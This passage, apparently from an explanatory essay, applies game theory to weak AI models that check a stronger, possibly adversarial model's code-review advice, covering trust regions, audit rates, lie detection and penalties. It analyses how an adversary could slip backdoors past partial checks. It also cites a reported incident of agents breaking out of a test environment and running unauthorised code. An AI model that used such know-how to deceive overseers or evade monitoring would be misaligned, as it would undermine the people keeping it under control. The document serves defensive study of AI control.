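2. Reports above h therefore come from two sources. A truthful adviser sends them with overall probability α(1 − h), and its average belief in those cases is (1 + h)/2. An adversary sends them with overall probability (1 − α)/2, and its average belief is 1/4.
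3. The weak model acts on h after all these reports, so h must equal the average probability of harm among them:

[α(1 − h)(1 + h)/2 + (1 − α)/8] / [α(1 − h) + (1 − α)/2] = h.

Multiplying out gives 4αh² − 4(1 + α)h + 1 + 3α = 0. One solution lies above 1, which is impossible for a probability, and the other is

h = [(1 + α) − √(1 + α − 2α²)] / (2α).

For α = 0.8, h is about 0.67. In 1,000 cases, the weak model would receive about 261 truthful reports above this limit and 100 false ones. The average probability of harm would be 0.84 for the truthful reports and 0.25 for the false ones. The average over all 361 is 0.67, the same as h.

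The table shows the trust region for several values of α. The last two columns give the worst-case loss that the weak model adds compared with knowing the strong model's true belief. A weak model that ignores the advice and always chooses 0.5 adds 0.083.

| α | Reports taken at face value | Added loss if it believes every report | Added loss with the trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | only 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.083 |
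| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.233 | 0.081 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.117 | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |

At α = 0.8, a weak model that believes everything does worse than one that ignores the adviser, but the trust region cuts the added loss by about 30%. Believing everything is safe only when α exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. At α = 1/2, the region shrinks to the prior, and at any lower α the weak model should ignore the adviser. Even at α = 0.99, it should treat a report that harm is certain as a 92% probability of harm.

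In this example, the weak model loses little by being somewhat wrong about α. If it uses the region for α = 0.9 when the true value is 0.8, its added loss is 0.064 instead of 0.059. The rule is still better than ignoring the adviser as long as the true α is above about 0.73.

### Combining the advice with the weak model's own evidence

Dworczak and Smolin obtain the same formula for a doctor who decides whether a patient needs more tests, using her own impression of the patient and an AI system's reading of a preliminary test. She and the AI have independent evidence, and each one's belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If overlooking a sick patient and testing a healthy one are equally bad, she should clip the AI's reports to the same limits as in the table. If overlooking a sick patient is worse, the trust region moves upward, so she accepts more of the alarming reports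 and fewer of the reassuring ones.

In the earlier code-review example, the loss from approving a harmful change is nine times the gain from approving a sound one, so the weak model should approve only if the probability of harm is below 10%. If α is 0.9 and half of all changes are harmful, Dworczak and Smolin's conditions give a trust region from about 0.25 to 0.77. That is only slightly higher than the region when the loss and gain are equal, which runs from 0.24 to 0.76.

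The weak model needs supporting evidence from its own inspection to approve a change, even when the strong model reports that the change is certainly safe. It treats that report as a 25% chance of harm and approves the change only if its own inspection, taken alone, also puts the probability of harm below about 25%. It treats a report of certain harm as a 77% chance of harm and blocks the change unless its own inspection, taken alone, puts the probability below about 3%.

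The weak model should also not share its own findings with the adviser. Dworczak and Smolin note that, in their framework, the receiver never benefits from disclosing its private information to the adviser. An adversary that could see which flaws the weak model had missed could limit its false reassurances to the changes containing those flaws.

### Why the rule needs no commitment

A weak model that fixes a rule in advance may have reason to break it after seeing the message. For example, if an adversary always reported a probability of 1, a report of 0.8 could come only from a truthful adviser, and the weak model would do better to accept it in full than to clip it to 0.67. But if the weak model did this regularly, the adversary would start reporting 0.8 too.

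In equilibrium, the adversary spreads its false reports so that this incentive never arises. For α = 0.8 in the example above, it can send about 77 false reports of certain harm for every 100 truthful ones, but only about 6 false reports of a 0.70 probability for every 100 truthful ones. After either report, Bayes' rule gives a 0.67 probability of harm. A weak model that updates correctly will therefore clip the reports even if it has not committed to doing so in advance.

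Dworczak and Smolin prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the adviser and the receiver each have a finite number of possible signals, and also when there are two states and a continuous range of beliefs. In such an equilibrium, the developer need not keep the rule secret, because the guaranteed payoff is calculated as if the adversary knows it. Learning the adversary's equilibrium strategy would not help the weak model either, since the rule is already the best response to it.

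But the weak model must calculate correctly or follow a rule that someone else has calculated. Dworczak and Smolin recommend that decision-makers set rules in advance for how to act on a system's outputs, instead of judging case by case whether to trust it. Recommendations outside the approved range could trigger further tests or require a person's approval.

### When an adversary can jam the signal

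Advice from a model that is more likely than not to be an adversary is worthless when there are two states, but with more states it can be useful at a much lower α. This is because an adversary can make the advice worthless only by *jamming* it, which means sending false messages in such proportions that no message changes the weak model's prior beliefs.

Suppose exactly one of 20 files contains a backdoor (hidden code that gives an attacker access), each file is equally likely to contain it, and the strong model can identify that file. To jam the advice, the adversary must make the message "file 7" equally likely wherever the backdoor is. When the backdoor is in file 7, a truthful adviser names that file, so the message has a probability of at least α. The adversary must therefore make the message at least that likely in every other case. The same holds for each of the 20 messages, and their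 probabilities add up to 1, so jamming is possible only if 20α is at most 1.

Suppose a weak model has time to inspect only one of 20 files for a backdoor. The adviser's suggestion is useful if α, the probability that the adviser is truthful, is above 1/20. If α is 0.1, the weak model finds the backdoor at least 10% of the time by following the advice, compared with 5% by picking a file at random, even though there is a 90% chance that the adviser is an adversary.

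Dworczak and Smolin call the lowest useful α the *minimal viable alignment*. They prove that with N states it lies between 1/N and 1/2, and that every value in this range occurs for some adviser. It can't exceed 1/2 because false reports are based on the same information as truthful ones, so false reports can't cancel out truthful ones when the false reports are less frequent.

Having many states does not guarantee a low threshold. In one of Dworczak and Smolin's examples, the adviser's possible beliefs are spread evenly in all directions around a central belief. An adversary can then report the exact opposite of any belief, and the threshold is 1/2 for any number of states. A low threshold also requires that the weak model can respond differently to different messages. If it has only two actions and no evidence of its own, the threshold is at least 1/2 regardless of the number of states.

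This favours asking where a flaw is over asking whether there is one when a developer has little trust in the strong model. An adversary can cancel out a truthful "yes" by answering "no" half the time, but it has to spread its false answers thinly when there are 20 possible locations. The advantage depends on the code having a flaw. If it may have none, the strong model can answer "nowhere", which is as risky to believe as any other assurance of safety.

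### All or nothing

If the weak model must approve or block a change and has no evidence of its own, the best rule is either to follow the strong model completely or to ignore it.

Let G be the average gain per change from approving everything that a truthful adviser would recommend, and let L be the average loss per change from approving everything else. In the running example, 80% of changes are sound and worth 1 each, so G = 0.8. The other 20% cost 9 each, so L = 1.8. Let x be the probability that the weak model approves a recommended change and y the probability that it approves one the strong model warns against, with y no larger than x. The guaranteed payoff is

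x[αG − (1 − α)L] + y[(1 − α)G − αL].

This expression is linear in x and y, so one of the extreme rules is always best. The weak model should block everything (x = y = 0), approve everything (x = y = 1) or follow the advice (x = 1, y = 0). Following the advice is strictly better than the other two if

α > max(L, G) / (L + G).

In the running example the threshold is 1.8/2.6, or about 0.69, which agrees with the earlier finding that following the advice is safe at α = 0.9 but not at 0.6.

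The threshold is lowest, at 1/2, when L equals G and the weak model would be undecided without advice. It rises as L and G move further apart, even for low-risk decisions. If nearly all changes are sound and the rest do little harm, G far exceeds L. The weak model can then approve everything without advice, and an adversary could do more damage by getting sound changes blocked than a truthful adviser could prevent by catching the few bad ones.

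### Catastrophic stakes

Suppose 95% of changes are sound and worth 1 each, and the other 5% are harmful. G is 0.95, and L depends on how much damage a harmful change does.

| Cost of a harmful change | L | Lowest α at which advice is worth following | Highest acceptable chance of an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.84 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.98 | 1 in 54 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.998 | 1 in 527 |

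When the stakes are high, the acceptable chance of an adversary is roughly G/L, so if the damage grows tenfold, that chance must fall tenfold. The weak model must also estimate α more precisely. If the damage is 10,000, following the advice has a guaranteed payoff of about +0.45 per change when α is 0.999 and about −4.1 when α is 0.99, so a developer needs to distinguish these two values to know whether the advice is worth using.

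AI advice makes the problem harder than the table shows, because α describes the model rather than the individual change. If the strong model is an adversary, it is one in every review, so the risk does not average out over many changes as independent errors would. A developer that could not survive one large loss should therefore require a higher α than the table gives.

The table also uses a fixed share of harmful changes. If the strong model writes the changes itself, an adversary can make all of them harmful. The lowest payoff it can cause is then the full loss from a harmful change. If that loss is 1,000, the threshold rises from 0.98 to about 0.999.

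The worst case may be too pessimistic, however. It assumes an adversary that identifies every harmful change and recommends them all, regardless of what happens after the first disaster. A real model with bad aims might lack the skill to do this, or might recommend fewer harmful changes to avoid discovery. But that restraint would offer little protection if the model were waiting for the one change that could do the most damage.

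### Checking reports against known statistics

The receiver may know facts that limit what an adversary can plausibly report. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile and whose claims must agree with statistics the receiver already has.

In the paper's opening example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. An AI receives a patient attribute that divides the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit. If the AI is hostile, it can report that nobody in the smaller group would benefit and that two-thirds of the larger group would. This report is consistent with the known success rate, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The decision-maker then treats everyone in the larger group, where nobody benefits.

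In code review, the corresponding check requires the strong model to object to the same share of changes as are harmful, which is 20% in the running example. An adversary could then get the harmful changes approved only by making all its objections to sound ones. Following its advice would give an average payoff of −1.2 instead of −1.8, and the threshold for α would fall from 0.69 to 0.60. But if only 5% of changes are harmful and each causes a loss of 1,000, the same check leaves the threshold at 0.98, because an adversary needs only a few false objections to get the catastrophic changes approved.

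Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the AI can affect by choosing which attributes it receives. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1% of them, a hostile AI can cause at most that 1% to receive the wrong treatment. For groups in which fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the best-case gain and worst-case loss shrink at a constant rate as the limit tightens. The limit therefore reduces how much is at stake without lowering the α at which the AI is worth using.

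As the decision-maker gives more weight to the worst case, it should stop relying on the AI for one group of patients at a time, starting with the groups whose need for treatment is most predictable and ending with those in which about half the patients need it. This matches the threshold formula above, in which advice remains worth the risk longest when the receiver is most undecided.

### Where could α come from?

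Dworczak and Smolin take α as given, but a developer has to estimate it. The most direct source is the developer's own case that its model has no dangerous aims. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed such a case by the AI company Anthropic for its model Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the claims that METR lists correspond to the ingredients of Bayes' rule:

- Models trained by current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. This gives a prior.
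- Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals. This is the observation.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests. This determines how much the observation is worth.

Suppose α starts at 0.9, a truthful model always passes the tests, and an adversary passes with probability q. After a pass, α is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1q), which is about 0.95 if q is 0.5 and 0.99 if q is 0.1. To reach the threshold for harmful changes with a loss of 10,000, the developer would need q to be below 1.7%, so the tests would have to catch more than 98% of adversarial models. That detection rate is hardest to demonstrate for the most capable models, whose advice is also the most valuable. A good track record could raise α further, but an adversary also has a strong incentive to build one.

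Developers currently express their confidence in words. In October 2025, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. In April 2026, it did not believe that Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. But it had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than before. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

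Such statements are hard to turn into a value for α. A reader might take "moderately confident" to mean anything from 0.7 to 0.95. Near the top of that range, advice would be worth following if the damage from a harmful change were 100, but even 0.95 is too low if the damage were 1,000. The statements are also narrower than α, because a model without dangerous goals can still give slanted advice, as experiments by Betley and colleagues showed. But counting every slanted answer as the work of an adversary would make α too low, because most slanted answers do far less damage than the worst case.

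### Do language models detect malicious advice?

The theory also assumes that the weak model follows the optimal rule for using advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to good and bad advice.

Six models attempted three kinds of task. In the one closest to code review, the model had to choose one of four proposed code changes. Only one fixed a security flaw, while the others only appeared to fix it or added new flaws. The model could read the code but not run it. The other two kinds of task were finding a safe download among websites with viruses and finding the best offer among online listings that included a scam.

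Another model, GPT-5, acted as the adviser. The researchers told it the correct answer and instructed it to either help or mislead, using one or two sentences of argument at each step. In one case, the misleading adviser dismissed the correct code change as "a paper shield" and listed unusual inputs that might get past it. The researchers told the receiving models that the suggestions came from an external adviser, but not what its aims were.

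The table gives the average success rates. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives the share of advice that would have to be helpful for receiving advice to be as good as receiving none.

| Task | No advice | Misleading advice | Helpful advice | Break-even share of helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a code change | 67% | 41% | 98% | 0.45 |
| Online shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% | 0.66 |
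| Finding a safe download | 79% | 29% | 83% | 0.92 |
| All tasks | 71% | 31% | 91% | 0.67 |

The models did not always follow misleading advice about code, so they needed a helpful share of at least 0.45 to do as well as they did alone. A model that always followed the advice would need at least 0.67. These break-even shares are not guarantees, because GPT-5 was probably not the worst possible adversary. The success rates also count all failures equally, although installing a virus is worse than overpaying for a phone.

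Resistance to misleading advice varied widely across models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell only from 70% to 60% on code changes but from 75% to 0% on downloads. GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 73% to 35% on code changes. A model's success without advice did not reliably predict its success under misleading advice. The figures for single models are rough because there were only ten problems each for code and shopping and four for downloads.

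The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When asked to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), they gave misleading advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of +0.54. For code changes, the averages were −0.32 and +0.92. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they trust the adviser naively, not because they cannot evaluate its proposals.

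In the theory, a message affects the receiver only by changing its probabilities, but text can also sway a language model in other ways. Robinson and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which internal OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. After another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

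### Two remedies

Robinson and colleagues' simpler remedy was to warn the models that the suggestion might be helpful or manipulative and tell them to follow it only if they believed it was correct. When the advice was misleading, the warning raised the average success rate by 18 percentage points across all tasks, but by less than one point for code changes. It also lowered success by 16 points when the advice was helpful, presumably because the models rejected some good suggestions.

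Their main remedy keeps the adviser's text away from the decision. One query extracts the recommended action from the advice. A separate query, which does not see the advice, rates that action with a value v between −1 and 1. Another query chooses an action without any advice. A simple formula then combines the results:

1. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the rating if the adviser is helpful, and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood if it is malicious. Bayes' rule turns these into a new probability that the adviser is helpful.
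2. It moves its current trust in the adviser, λ, part of the way toward this probability. The step is larger when the rating is more extreme, but never more than half the distance.
3. It follows the adviser only if λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds on its own. If the two recommended actions are the same, there is nothing to decide.

If λ starts at 0.5, a single message can raise it to 0.75 at most, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on its own would not defer to a new adviser after one message, however good the advice looked. The trust region also limits how far any one report can move the weak model, but without rating the report's content.

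For code changes, this procedure achieved a success rate of 63% under misleading advice and 83% under helpful advice, compared with 41% and 98% without it. The procedure therefore raises the success rate if less than about 60% of the advice is helpful, and lowers it if more is. Over all tasks, it removed most of the harm from misleading advice but also most of the benefit from helpful advice, with success rates of 67% and 74%, close to the 71% that the models achieved without an adviser.

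Whether advice is worth using also depends on the receiving model's own judgement. In an additional test with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning protected them better than the procedure did. A weak model would have the same difficulty with any plan it could not evaluate, which is when it most needs a stronger model's advice.

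## What does checking a small part of the advice achieve?

A weak model that cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to check one part of it. From that check, it can learn about much more than the part itself, provided the strong model helps choose which part to check.

### One test for two skills

*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) describes a firm hiring a programmer. The candidate has a maths skill x and a coding skill y, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. She knows both and wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible. The firm has time for one test, which measures one skill exactly.

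If the firm picks the test, it learns one skill and nothing about the other. If the candidate picks, she chooses her better subject, so the firm also learns that the other skill is lower. But the firm can learn both skills exactly if it lets her choose the odds of getting each test. It asks her for p = x/(x + y), the share of her total that comes from maths, then gives her the maths test with probability p and the coding test with probability 1 − p.

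Suppose x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, so the truthful p is 2/3. If the firm gives a maths test, it sees 0.6, takes this to be two-thirds of the total and concludes that the total is 0.9. If it gives a coding test instead, it sees 0.3, takes this to be one-third of the total and again concludes 0.9. The firm can work out both skills from one test because the stated odds give their ratio and the test result gives the scale.

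If the candidate asks for some other odds p̂, the firm's estimate is x/p̂ after a maths test and y/(1 − p̂) after a coding test. Her average estimate is then

p̂ · x/p̂ + (1 − p̂) · y/(1 − p̂) = x + y,

which is what she would have got by telling the truth.

| Chance of a maths test she asks for | Estimate after maths test | Estimate after coding test | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
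| 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.67 (truthful) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Asking for fewer maths tests has three effects that cancel exactly: it makes a maths result look more impressive, makes that result less likely, and makes a coding result look worse.

The same method works for any number of parts if the firm tests each with a probability equal to its share of the total. The firm doesn't need to know how common each skill level is. It also doesn't need to commit to the odds in advance, because once it has heard them it expects to learn the same from either test. A weak model could use the method on a strong model that has written two modules and aims for a high estimate of their combined quality. The strong model would have to be able to judge the quality of its own modules, but Carroll and Egorov note that small errors in this judgment do little harm here. They would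 do much more harm if the strong model had to state the quality of each module and the weak model treated any mismatch as a lie.

### Parts that replace each other and parts that need each other

The example works because the candidate's payoff is a sum. Carroll and Egorov ask which other payoffs let the receiver learn everything from one check. Let V(a₁, a₂) be the adviser's payoff if the receiver believes the two parts have qualities a₁ and a₂, with V(0, 0) = 0.

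The payoff V is *submodular* if improving one part adds less when the other part is better, and *supermodular* if it adds more. For example, if a developer will use only the better of two fixes for the same bug, then V = max(a₁, a₂), which is submodular. If a product is only as good as the weaker of its login page and the database behind it, then V = min(a₁, a₂), which is supermodular. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is possible whenever V is submodular and impossible whenever it is strictly supermodular. Full learning is also possible in the borderline case, where V is a sum.

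Suppose the advice has two parts. The adviser claims a₁ for the first and a₂ for the second, and the receiver checks them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, respectively. An adviser caught lying gets nothing, which is the harshest penalty available.

- An adviser whose second part is worthless gets away with the claim if the receiver checks the first part. Honesty would earn it V(a₁, 0), so deterring it requires p₁V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0).
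- An adviser whose first part is worthless must be deterred too, which requires p₂V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(0, a₂).
- Since p₁ + p₂ = 1, adding the two conditions gives V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂).

For a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.3, the two alternative fixes satisfy this condition, since 0.6 is less than 0.9, but the login page and database do not, since 0.3 is more than 0. To deter both liars, the receiver would have to check each part every time, but it has only one check.

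Carroll and Egorov don't discuss AI-written code, but their result suggests that the hard case for partial checking is output that any single flaw can ruin, such as secure software or a mathematical proof. If one of 20 files contains a backdoor, as in the earlier example, checking one random file will usually miss it.

But V is the adviser's payoff, not the value of the work to the developer. A developer that trains the strong model could give it credit for each sound part separately, which would make V a sum even if the finished program needs every part. This helps only if the model's payoff depends on that credit. A saboteur gains most when the weak model accepts a backdoored module as sound. Carroll and Egorov extend their result to advisers whose payoff depends on the true state, but only if posing as another type never gives an adviser more than both types would get from honesty, a condition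 that a saboteur violates.

### Letting the adviser point

The method of chosen odds also fails when the decision is yes or no. If the firm hires everyone whose estimated total exceeds 1, the candidate with a total of 0.9 should ask for equal odds. Half the time, the firm will then estimate her total at 1.2 and hire her, whereas it would never hire her if she were honest.

As explained earlier, an adviser that always wants approval cannot influence such a decision without any checks. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) shows that a single check can give it influence, because the adviser's message can affect what gets checked.

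Suppose a code change has two attributes, each good or bad with equal probability. Its value is the number of good attributes. The weak model gains this value minus a bar p if it approves the change, and 0 if it blocks the change. The strong model names the better attribute, or either one if they are equal. The weak model checks the named attribute and approves the change if that attribute is good.

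The named attribute is good unless both are bad, so the weak model approves 75% of changes. Its average payoff is (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2) − 0.75p, or 1 − 0.75p. If it ignored the message and checked an attribute at random, it would approve half of the changes. Those changes would have an average value of 1.5, so its average payoff would be 0.5(1.5 − p).

| Bar p | Check a random attribute | Check the named attribute | Check the other attribute | Check both |
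|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At a bar of 0.8, one good attribute is enough to justify approval. The strong model will point to a good attribute if there is one, so checking only that attribute is as useful as checking both. The strong model benefits too, because the weak model approves 75% of its changes instead of 50%.

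At a bar above 1, a change is worth approving only if both attributes are good. The weak model then does better by checking the attribute that the strong model did not name. But if it did, the strong model would start naming the change's worse attribute, and the equilibrium would disappear. Ball and Gao's proof implies that for bars between 1 and 1.5, every equilibrium gives the same approval rates as a random check. This is the single-flaw problem again, though here the adviser's only goal is to get approval, not to do harm.

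With more attributes, the adviser can name several of the best ones, and the receiver checks one of those at random. Ball and Gao's example has four attributes, and every number of good ones from zero to four is equally likely. Naming the single best attribute works up to a bar of 1.67, naming the best two works up to 2, and naming the best three works up to 2.33. Naming more attributes works up to a higher bar because the named attributes are closer to a random sample.

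Pointing also works only for attributes that the weak model knows to ask about. In the Django case from the beginning, the patch let the number 1 through because its author had overlooked a requirement. A pointer to the best parts of that patch would have led the reviewer away from the missed requirement.

### The best rule for the receiver

Ball and Gao ask what the two sides will do if neither can commit in advance. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) ask which rule a receiver should commit to if it wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Their adviser also wants approval in every case.

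In Glazer and Rubinstein's first example, a request has two aspects, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and it deserves approval if the values add up to at least 1. A receiver that checks one aspect without listening to the adviser does best to approve if that aspect is at least 1/2, and it is wrong in a quarter of cases. If it instead lets the adviser choose which aspect to show, and approves if that one is at least 2/3, it is wrong in only a sixth of cases. The threshold is higher because the adviser will show the aspect with the higher value. This rule still wrongly approves a request with values of 0.7 and 0.1 and wrongly rejects one with 0.6 and 0.6, but Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

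In other cases, the best rule involves randomness. Suppose a request has three aspects, each good or bad with equal probability, and deserves approval if at least two are good. The receiver should ask the adviser to name two good aspects and then check one of them at random. This rule gives the wrong decision in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness.

Glazer and Rubinstein also give a limit that supports the inference about single flaws. Suppose a request deserves approval only if both of its aspects are good, and the receiver can check only one. One adviser has two good aspects, another has only the first good, and a third has only the second good. Under any rule, the probabilities of a mistake for these three advisers add up to at least 1. The receiver can respond to the fully good adviser's message in four ways. If it rejects the request, it makes a mistake.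 If it checks the first aspect, the adviser with only that aspect good can send the same message and pass. If it checks the second, the other flawed adviser can do the same. If it approves without checking, both flawed advisers can pass.

The receiver can carry out the best rule in this model without committing to it in advance. For any finite problem with two aspects, Glazer and Rubinstein construct an equilibrium in which following the rule is the receiver's best choice even after it receives the message. But many other equilibria are worse, so a receiver that can announce its rule in advance still has an advantage.

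*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested a version of this game with people. Each aspect was a whole number from 1 to 9, and a request deserved approval if the two added up to at least 11. The receiver's best rule is to approve if the aspect they see is at least 7, which gives the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible combinations. In one treatment the receiver chose which aspect to see, and in the other the sender did. When senders chose, they typically showed the stronger aspect and exaggerated the weaker one. Receivers earned less than the best rule would have given them, because they applied their strategies inconsistently, but they earned about the same whether they or the senders chose.

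### Lie detectors

A weak model that can't establish the truth may still notice a lie, for example by spotting a contradiction. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) points out that Kartik's model of lying costs doesn't allow for lies to be detected.

How much an imperfect lie detector helps depends on whether the sender and receiver share any interests. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that when their interests partly agree, a detector can make full honesty an equilibrium even if it catches fewer than half of all lies. A 2018 working paper by Dziuda and Salas considers a sender and receiver with no shared interests. Full honesty is then impossible, according to *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025).

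The code-review example shows what a detector does in the second case. Again, 20% of changes are harmful and the weak model should approve a change only if the probability of harm is below 10%. The strong model always wants approval, so it reports "safe" every time. The detector flags a false report with probability q and never flags a true one. Among the reports it does not flag, the share of harmful changes is

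0.2(1 − q) / [0.8 + 0.2(1 − q)].

This is below 10% only if q is above 5/9 (about 0.56). With a weaker detector, the weak model still blocks everything. If q is 0.8, the weak model can approve every unflagged change and earn 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average.

Min and Ederer assume instead that the sender commits to a reporting policy. With the same numbers and no detector, the sender's best policy is to report "safe" for all sound changes and 44% of harmful ones, which leaves the weak model just willing to approve. With a detector that catches 40% of lies, the sender reports "safe" for 74% of harmful changes. The share of harmful changes among unflagged "safe" reports is again 10%, so the developer gains nothing. The developer benefits only when the detector catches more than 5/9 of lies, the same threshold as before. Min and Ederer also find that if the sender can commit only partly, a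 better detector may make the receiver worse off.

### How often must the weak model audit?

Detection can do more if a caught liar loses something. Let g be what the adviser gains from an undetected lie, F what it loses if the weak model catches it, and q the probability of being caught, all compared with honesty. The lie is worth (1 − q)g − qF on average, so it does not pay if

q ≥ g / (g + F).

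If the weak model audits a share s of all reports, and auditing a false report exposes the lie with probability d, then the probability of catching a lie is q = sd. So s must be at least g / [d(g + F)].

| Penalty compared with gain (F/g) | Audit rate if audits catch every lie | Audit rate if audits catch half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | not possible |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
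| 99 | 1% | 2% |

The first row shows why the penalty for a false claim must go beyond rejecting it. If an adviser that is caught loses only what it would have gained, it risks nothing by trying, so no audit rate below 100% will deter it.

The formula also explains how often the firm tests coding in the hiring example. Suppose a candidate with a maths skill of 0.6 and no coding skill claims a coding skill of 0.3. She would gain 0.3 if she got away with it, and lose 0.6 if she were caught and the firm treated her as worthless. To deter this lie, the firm must test coding with a probability of at least 0.3/0.9, or one-third, which is the probability it uses.

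If a single flaw is hidden in one of 20 files and an audit covers one file, the chance d that the audit catches it is 1/20. Even if the weak model audits every change, the penalty must then be at least 19 times the gain from lying. False alarms also raise the audit rate needed to deter lying, because an honest adviser sometimes pays the penalty too and so has less reason to stay honest. If the penalty is nine times the gain (F = 9g) and audits catch 80% of lies, the necessary rate is 12.5%, rising to about 16% if audits also mistake 20% of honest reports for lies.

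Economists have studied costly audits since Townsend's 1979 article on contracts in which one side can pay to verify what the other privately knows, such as an insured person's wealth. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) found the best way to give a single item to one of several claimants when checking each claim is costly. Ball and Gao note that economists in this field look for the best rule for a receiver that can commit to it.

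Commitment matters here because if the threat of an audit deters every lie, audits find nothing. If each audit uses resources, the weak model then does better by skipping them, and once it does, the strong model can gain by lying again. Carroll and Egorov's method of chosen odds largely avoids this problem, since the weak model still needs the test result to learn the total. For other audits, a developer has an advantage over a human manager, because the developer can write the audit rate into the software so the weak model can't change it.

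### What could serve as a penalty for a model?

A language model has no money to lose, so it can't be penalized financially for lying to an auditor as a company can. At least three things could substitute for a financial penalty, but whether each works depends on the model's goals.

The weak model can reject a whole submission because of one false claim. Carroll and Egorov compare this to an insurer that may refuse all of a client's claims once it has shown that one is false. This rule works on any model whose goals include getting its honest work approved, and it needs no further training. The developer also loses the good parts of a rejected submission and will be tempted to make exceptions, so the rule has to be automatic.

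During training, the developer can lower the strong model's reward for each lie that an audit exposes. The developer then sets g and F, at least as far as reward is concerned. This penalty changes how the model behaves later, whether or not the prospect of a penalty deters it. But it applies only to lies that the audits can expose, and training could teach the model to tell lies that they can't. The strong model should therefore not be able to predict which claims the weak model will check.

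The developer can also use the model less or replace it, but this deters a model only if its aims extend beyond the current task.

None of these penalties is likely to deter a model that is waiting for one catastrophic opportunity. If a successful attack is worth 100 times as much to the model as everything the developer could take from it, F/g is 0.01 and audits would have to catch 99% of lies. Audits can still limit the damage. If the weak model checks a random half of all recommended changes with a test that is always right, it halves the loss that an adversary can cause. In the code-review example, the strong model's advice is then worth following if the probability α that it is truthful is above 0.53, instead of 0.69. When a harmful change causes a loss of 1,000 and 5% of changes are harmful, the threshold falls only from 0.98 to 0.96.

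The developer must also decide which statements to punish. *Truth and Deception* notes that an authority can detect a literal untruth by comparing the statement with an agreed language, but to prove deception it must work out what the receiver came to believe. In that paper's model, a heavy penalty for deception makes messages more informative, though also more exaggerated in a predictable way. The most efficient way to get full information in the model is to add an extra penalty for statements that are both untrue and misleading. For a weak model that reads many reports, this would mean reserving the most severe response for false claims that would have changed its decision, such as "all tests pass", rather than harmless errors of wording.

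### When cheaper checking backfires

So far, more checking has helped the receiver or made no difference. But when checking becomes easier, the adviser may respond by supplying less information, and the receiver can end up knowing less than before.

*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies a sender that wants approval and pays for the evidence it provides. The sender commits to a way of producing this evidence before it knows the truth. Each receiver then sees the evidence and decides whether to pay for a check that reveals the truth.

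In one example that meets their conditions, a proposal has a 20% chance of being good, and receivers approve it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. A wrong decision lowers a receiver's payoff by 1. A check lowers it by an amount that varies between receivers, from 0 up to a maximum that is 0.83 at first and later drops to 0.5.

| | Expensive checks | Cheaper checks |
|---|---|---|
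| Average cost of a check | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Evidence from the sender | exposes 75% of bad proposals | none |
| Receivers that check | 24% | 40% |
| Receivers that end up certain of the truth | 84% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions | 8% | 12% |
| Receiver's average loss, including checks | 0.14 | 0.16 |

When checking is hard, the sender provides evidence that identifies 60% of proposals as bad and leaves the other 40% with an even chance of being good. Receivers approve 70% of this second group, because many of them don't check. Once checking is easier, every receiver would check these proposals and half would fail, so the approval rate would drop to 50%. The evidence is then no longer worth providing, and the sender stops. Receivers check more often as a result, but not enough to make up for the lost evidence, so both they and the sender are worse off.

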